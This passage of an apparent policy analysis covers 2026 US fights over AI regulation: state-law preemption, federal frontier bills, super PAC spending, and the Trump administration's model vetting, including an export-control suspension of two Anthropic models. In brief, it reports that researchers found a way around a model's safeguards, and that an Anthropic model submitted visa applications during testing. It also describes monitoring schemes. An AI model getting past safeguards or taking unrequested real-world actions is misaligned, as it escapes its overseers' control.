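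The largest AI companies also have less control over Congress than the capture theory suggests. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings that September had run into political intransigence in Washington. Three years after Altman's testimony, companies that wanted rules to shut out competitors had not obtained them from Congress.

Federal lobbying disclosures can't show which motive matters most, because companies must report which bills they lobbied on and roughly how much they spent, but not which side they took. The companies' private comments on the text of the FRONTIER Act would be more useful than any other documents. Sacks's theory would gain support if the companies asked Congress to lower the threshold to cover smaller developers, or to make audits costlier than safety required. Requests for weaker audits and a faster override of state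 laws would instead match what a16z has long asked for.

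## What has political spending against AI regulation achieved?

By December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, as their opponents wanted. Investors and AI executives spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, hoping for a friendlier Congress. The spending may have deterred some legislators from taking up AI regulation, which would be hard to detect. But the federal bills grew stricter while the super PACs were spending, and the industry lost the contested November race on which it spent the most.

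### The case for one national rule

Like a16z, President Trump has complained about differing state laws. In a post on November 18, 2025, he called for one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The argument is strongest for laws on how companies build models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and has to satisfy the strictest state. It is weaker for laws on how AI is used, because an employer can follow Colorado's rules on hiring software in Colorado and ignore them elsewhere.

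The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state and local AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). Frontier laws could account for very little of that. If ten large developers each paid about $1.5 million a year, The Future Society's highest figure for one model, separately in all 50 states, they would pay $750 million a year in total, or 1.25 percent of the estimated average saving of $60 billion a year. The comparison is loose because the association counted savings to the government, not to developers, but it suggests that any large saving would have to come from pausing other kinds of AI law.

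Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has no frontier law to replace them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, argues that state legislators have acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. Few of the state laws in the patchwork cover frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

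Much of the argument in 2026 was over whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states can't demand more than the federal rule. Under a floor they can, so

rule a developer must meet = the strictest of the federal rule and all the state rules

A federal floor protects people in states with weak laws or none, but it doesn't help an investor who fears that California will set the rules for the whole country.

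### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban came with no federal safety rules. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to tie it to federal internet grants, but Republicans who wanted to protect their states' grants resisted, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, PYMNTS reported. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. Democrats, social conservatives and Republicans concerned about states' rights defeated it together, according to a news report reposted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies.

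Republican leaders tried again that November to override state AI laws, this time through the yearly defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Proposals ranged from a limited override to federal text that mirrored California's SB 53. The heads of the armed services committees worried about losing votes for the whole bill, and two prominent Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed overriding the states. By December 3 the leaders had given up on using the defence bill and were "looking at other places", according to Belanger (2025), *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

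Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI rules the administration considered too burdensome would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order doesn't cancel any law by itself, but it lets federal lawyers ask a court to do so and gives states a financial reason to back down.

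In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page plan asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that Congress would find it extremely hard to pass anything like the plan, even with Republicans in control. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invited comments on a draft statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no power to override state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it unclear whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

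Colorado is the best example of a state that retreated, although the 2024 AI law it replaced was not a frontier law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over that law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but legislators had already amended the original law and might have weakened it anyway.

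### The rising price of preemption

The early plans to override state laws included nothing in exchange. Later plans imposed more and more duties on developers, and the latest would leave stricter state laws in force.

| Plan | Effect on state laws | Duties on developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban | None | Senate removed the ban |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | None | In force, with no court ruling |
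| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on model development | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties in three areas | Similar, with licensed auditors | In committee, while Trahan revises it |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care, and government power to block a release | No agreed bill |
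| House plans, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | Tests or audits, and government power to block a model | One revised bill and one discussion draft |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party. They argued for greater uniformity in an accompanying article, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explained that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left laws on the use of AI in place. This division matches the strongest part of the argument against a patchwork of state laws.

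The draft federal law could have been harsher on large developers than the California law it would have replaced. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, including for models they use only internally. The penalty for breaking its safety rules was up to $1 million a day, so a developer that broke them for 30 days could have owed $30 million. California caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

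People disagreed about what the draft would do to state frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state laws the article had described, including Illinois's.

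The sponsors faced criticism from both sides. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

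Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the plan within seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed from the June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the auditors, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

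Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI was only partly satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

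### The Senate talks and the turn to a floor

In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, negotiated with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would have gone further both in overriding state AI laws and in regulating developers. Developers would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took these terms from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

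Under this plan, the investors who had campaigned for preemption would have had to accept major concessions in return. The plan included a power to block model releases, which no state had given itself, and a duty of care, which was one of the provisions of SB 1047 that a16z had fought hardest.

Other groups didn't like the exchange either. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and minimum federal rules that states could add to. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that week that Trump still opposed regulation. By September 28 the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one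 on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

After the elections, House members stopped offering a ceiling on state rules. On November 19 Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a federal rule replaces weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Judges would have to decide which laws are weaker, which could be difficult if, for example, a state demanded incident reports sooner than the federal law but required no audits. In early December Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version.

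On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for some unintended harms that their models cause to third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious frontier bills. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence before each release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim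 and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

These are still proposals, and only one Republican has put her name to any of the three. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Two super PAC networks

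A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Both took money from people who run AI companies, so not all AI money went toward opposing regulation.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, much the same programme as a16z's. Brockman's support for the network is in tension with OpenAI's public position, since the company endorsed state bills on auditing during the same months.

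Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Sledge links to a July 2026 Reuters report of a $20 million donation. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but it may not reduce the total spent on them, because a non-profit that can pay for its policy work with the donation has more of its other money left for elections.

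Both networks have one arm for each party, a method that Leading the Future took from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake, with a16z among its largest donors, spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. It built up a large fund and used some of it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and to support allies and possible allies in both parties. Such a fund can be useful even when unspent, because legislators know it could be used against them.

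Some counts of spending on the 2026 elections combine the crypto and AI industries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts their joint spending at $250 million, of which crypto groups spent about $170 million. White's tracker attributes $79 million to AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive defeat of the year, in Ohio's Senate race, cost the crypto industry $64 million, so it isn't evidence of what AI spending achieved.

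### Alex Bores's primary

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assembly member and a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June 2026.

Bores's defeat does not prove that the investors' money worked, since the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Leading the Future spent a little over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. (The two figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total.) The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one of its best-known opponents out of Congress without putting an ally in his place.

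The primary may also have drawn attention to the issue the investors wanted to keep quiet. Sledge suggests the race may have forced the industry out of public view. Nobody can say how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything, because the attacks lost him votes but also made him much better known.

### The November results

Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. Five days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He thinks they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and the automation of jobs. That may be right, but Fairshake had always spent small sums on likely winners, so some of the spending on safe seats was probably planned from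 the start.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election. Of that, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

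Graham's defeat is weak evidence about AI policy, because Republicans did badly across the country and Democrats won both chambers. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those Leading the Future supported. The tally suggests that party mattered more. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

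Data centres are a partial exception. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day, and Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to the centres helped shape key races. But opponents often worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so their votes don't show support for safety frameworks or audits, even if those votes made the AI industry's backing a liability for candidates.

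### How much influence did the money buy?

Win rates are a poor measure of a super PAC's influence because it can raise its rate by backing candidates in safe seats. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats are also weak evidence that its money elected anyone.

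Money spent on a safe seat may still buy goodwill, because a member of Congress who didn't need the help may remember who offered it or hope for more in a harder election. Researchers could test this by comparing the AI votes of members Leading the Future backed with those of similar colleagues who received nothing. They would have to account for the network choosing people who already agreed with it.

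Deterrence is a more plausible route to influence, because a network can attack one legislator and frighten hundreds. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI law might reason roughly like this:

expected cost of sponsoring = chance of becoming a target × damage if targeted

Bores's primary showed that the damage to a targeted legislator could be large, but the chance of becoming a target is small if many legislators sponsor such laws at once. Spending $8.1 million against each of the 435 House members would cost about $3.5 billion, and the $20 million that Leading the Future had left would pay for only two more $8.1 million campaigns. Its donors could refill the fund quickly, so the threat remains, though it is less frightening than it was before November.

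Little since June suggests that the threat deterred legislators. Obernolte, Trahan and their four co-sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and the bills that followed were stricter. California's legislators also passed two bills on AI auditors after the primary, even though Bores had become a target for a law he wrote as a state legislator. The networks may still have deterred some legislators, since those who quietly dropped a bill would have left no record.

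Public opinion probably limited what the money could do. Stigler's theory depends on voters not noticing what an industry asks for, which was fairly true of crypto regulation in 2024 but not of AI regulation in 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A candidate who sides with the industry risks losing votes that its advertisements may not win back.

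The timing also separates the effect of election spending from that of other kinds of influence. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium before Leading the Future existed, so the network's money did not contribute to that defeat. The executive order of December 2025 came before the network had spent heavily on any election. Andreessen Horowitz's regular contact with White House officials, which costs far less than $25 million a person, is a more likely explanation for the order than a super PAC's threat to members of Congress.

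Congress has passed no binding law on frontier models, which is one thing Leading the Future wanted. The network can't take much credit for this, because Congress had also failed to pass one before the network was founded. The same deadlock has kept Congress from overriding the states. If it continues, the laws in California, New York and Illinois will stay in force, and other states will be free to add their own.

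## What happened when the Trump administration began vetting models itself?

In 2026 the Trump administration arranged early government access to new models, forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for 18 days, and collected safety promises from six large companies. Many investors had backed Trump in 2024 to keep the federal government out of such decisions. Only the action against Anthropic clearly bound a developer by law. Officials worked out much of the rest in private with a few companies, an approach more open to regulatory capture than the state laws the investors fought.

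### The June executive order

On May 21, Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing frontier models, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A consultant cited by PPC Land named David Sacks among those who had pushed back.

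Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on June 2, without a ceremony. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
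- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
- If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers. The order rules out using the review process to create a compulsory licence or "preclearance", and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is the kind of law enforcement Andreessen Horowitz recommends.

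PPC Land called the logic "structurally identical" to that of President Biden's revoked order. Biden had required developers to report on large models, while Trump asked them for the models themselves but let them refuse.

The shorter limit weakened much of the argument about losing ground to China, since a 30-day delay would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead instead of half.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

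Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Both models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was on general release.

The directive relied on export controls, which treat giving restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no similar earlier use of American export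 controls.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos. Amazon is both a large investor in Anthropic and a developer of competing models, so the government's action could both hurt and help it financially.

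Anthropic disputed the grounds for the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with the American and British governments before release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check the government's case without a written explanation.

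The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and general access to Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

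The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The technology site Noqta (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if "circumstances change".

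The June 2 order did not prevent any of this, because it left agencies' existing powers intact. Two models needed a licence ten days after Trump disavowed a licensing system for AI models.

Andreessen Horowitz had feared that court orders under SB 1047 would suddenly cut businesses off from a model. The Commerce Department did this by letter, without a court order. An 18-day suspension would cost about €10 million before any lost sales, based on the earlier estimate of €17 million a month for holding back a €2 billion model.

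### OpenAI and Meta

Much less is public about the administration's dealings with OpenAI and Meta. Masnick, linking to a CNN report of June 25, wrote that the government had made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. This may have been a request rather than a legal order, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request. Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

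Meta was the only leading American developer that refused to let officials examine its models before release, and Masnick cites reports that this infuriated the administration. Meta's resistance apparently softened. In early August it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at a White House meeting on the finished review framework, according to Goryachev's (2026) blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. Meta's attendance does not show that it agreed to reviews, but by September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was publicly defending a broader set of commitments.

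### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

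- monitoring its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The one-page accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), though the six signatories did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

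In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to take the work further. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. Kupor's appointment gives the firm a former colleague on the body that negotiates with AI developers, though his old job doesn't prove that he favours the firm.

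The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On October 15 it commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

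The accord's promises had no deadlines until December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold its first review by a board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December requirement on auditors just by signing a contract.

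| Federal measure | Companies involved | Legal force on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Any developer that volunteers | None |
| Export controls, June 12 to 30 | Anthropic | Binding |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| Deadlines agreed in December | The same, with Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI | None |

Other laws could still make the promises partly enforceable. A company that told customers about audits it never carried out might face an FTC deception claim. A large developer that wrote the four layers into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 would have to follow them.

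### How the opponents responded

Sacks treated the accord as a success, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. This is consistent with his objection to the longer review in May, since the accord gives the government no power to delay a model. His support is harder to reconcile with his 2025 complaint that Anthropic was using safety rules for regulatory capture, because Anthropic and five other large companies will meet regularly under the accord to update safety standards, without smaller competitors.

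Andreessen and Horowitz had been among the loudest critics of Biden's order, but they appear to have been quiet about the June actions. Masnick wrote on June 29 that it was "crickets from Marc and Ben". Their firm and Y Combinator did sign the July open letter, but the letter defended open-weight models and did not address the government's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6, which are closed.

Open-source advocates saw the June actions mainly as a sign of what might come next. A week after the Anthropic directive, Lambert and Xu wrote that it might be "the opening salvo of more AI regulation to come". They feared that later measures would restrict open models, even by accident, but accepted that the security effects of open models near the frontier were "worth monitoring".

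The most direct criticism came in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which 28 groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish the review framework. The signatories included groups that want stronger AI safeguards, such as ARI, and free-market groups that usually oppose regulation, such as the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They argued that keeping the framework confidential "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs" and that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". This is the Little Tech argument, whose best-known advocates supported the Trump administration.

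### Were the investors inconsistent?

Masnick thinks the events of June show that Andreessen and Horowitz never cared much about AI policy. He writes that Trump introduced "a much dumber and much worse version" of what they had accused Biden of doing, and that they did not object. He concludes that they wanted access and power, citing the 2024 podcast on which they explained their support for Trump. They complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden and that the Securities and Exchange Commission chairman had turned down at least half a dozen requests, whereas Trump had given them a three-hour dinner.

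The best answer is Horowitz's own statement on the same podcast that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." By June 2026 models had become good enough at hacking that the NSA wanted to test them, and Horowitz could reasonably think this met his condition. The June 2 order is also voluntary, focuses on cybersecurity and pairs its reviews with prosecutions for misuse, so an investor could accept it and still reject a law like SB 1047.

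This defence works for the order but not for the action against Anthropic. The government restricted a product because someone might misuse it, without telling the company of any resulting harm. That is the precautionary approach Horowitz compared to banning cars. He had also criticised the Biden White House for assuming that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", and the Trump administration then negotiated its review framework with about four companies.

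The investors' silence is weak evidence of what they thought. They may have objected privately, through their firm's regular contacts at the White House. They may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with an administration that could restrict companies they own shares in, including OpenAI. Either explanation is more charitable than Masnick's, but a startup founder without such contacts could have relied only on public criticism.

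### Private negotiation or written rules?

Before the action against Anthropic, the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had titled their analysis of the executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call", according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The table compares federal vetting in 2026 with SB 53, the lightest of the written rules that the investors' allies had resisted.

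| | Federal vetting in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Classified threshold and confidential framework | Public thresholds and published safety plans |
| Appeal | No rights under the order, and little court review of export controls | The state must prove a violation in court to collect a fine |
| Equal treatment | Separate terms for each company | The same duties for every developer above the thresholds |
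| Small firms | No revenue exemption, and selected partners get models first | Most duties begin at $500 million in revenue |

The difference is greatest in companies' ability to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court. In practice, Anthropic could either negotiate or leave its best models switched off. The company said it supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

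Unequal treatment is hard to prove or rule out without published standards. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's models may really have posed the greatest danger in June. But if the government had published how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts, outsiders could have checked whether officials applied the same test to GPT-5.6.

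Small firms could lose out even if officials never examine their models. Companies on the list of trusted partners can use a powerful new model before their competitors can. If the list includes an established security company but not a startup selling the same service, the government has helped decide which one succeeds. The order contains no public criteria for the list. A startup that trained a model unusually good at hacking could also meet the NSA's threshold, which depends on the model's ability, not the company's revenue. The startup could decline the review, but Meta's experience suggests that refusing has bad consequences.

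These conditions make capture easier but don't prove that it has happened. Anthropic suffered most from the government's discretion in June, which fits poorly with Sacks's charge against the company. The settlement let Anthropic help write standards with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the company hopes their framework will become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". If the government adopts a scale that fits those companies' own safeguards, newcomers and open-weight developers will bear more of the burden. The most important evidence for testing a claim of capture is who asked for which clause, and outsiders will struggle to find that out because the talks are private.

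### The case for discretion

Officials can act much faster than legislators. California took two years to get from Scott Wiener's first outline of SB 1047 to a signed frontier law, SB 53, which gives the state no power to stop a release. If a model could help an enemy break into power stations, a government that had to wait for a new statute, or even an ordinary lawsuit, might act too late. The 18-day suspension was also easy to reverse, whereas a badly written law can stay in force for years.

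Secrecy has a purpose too. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn which weaknesses worried American officials. A public hearing could also expose the source of intelligence about an attack. And a threshold based on current tests can keep up with changes in AI better than a fixed compute threshold.

These are good reasons to keep some evidence secret and to let officials act in an emergency. They don't justify keeping the framework's procedures or the criteria for trusted partners secret, and the coalition accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions. Congress could let officials suspend a model at once, but require them to give written reasons within days and have the suspension expire after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. American judges already review classified evidence in private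 in other national security cases. Several of the bills in Congress would write a power to block models into law. Under such rules, a company in Anthropic's position would still have lost access to its models on that Friday evening, but it would have known when the government had to justify the suspension and to whom.
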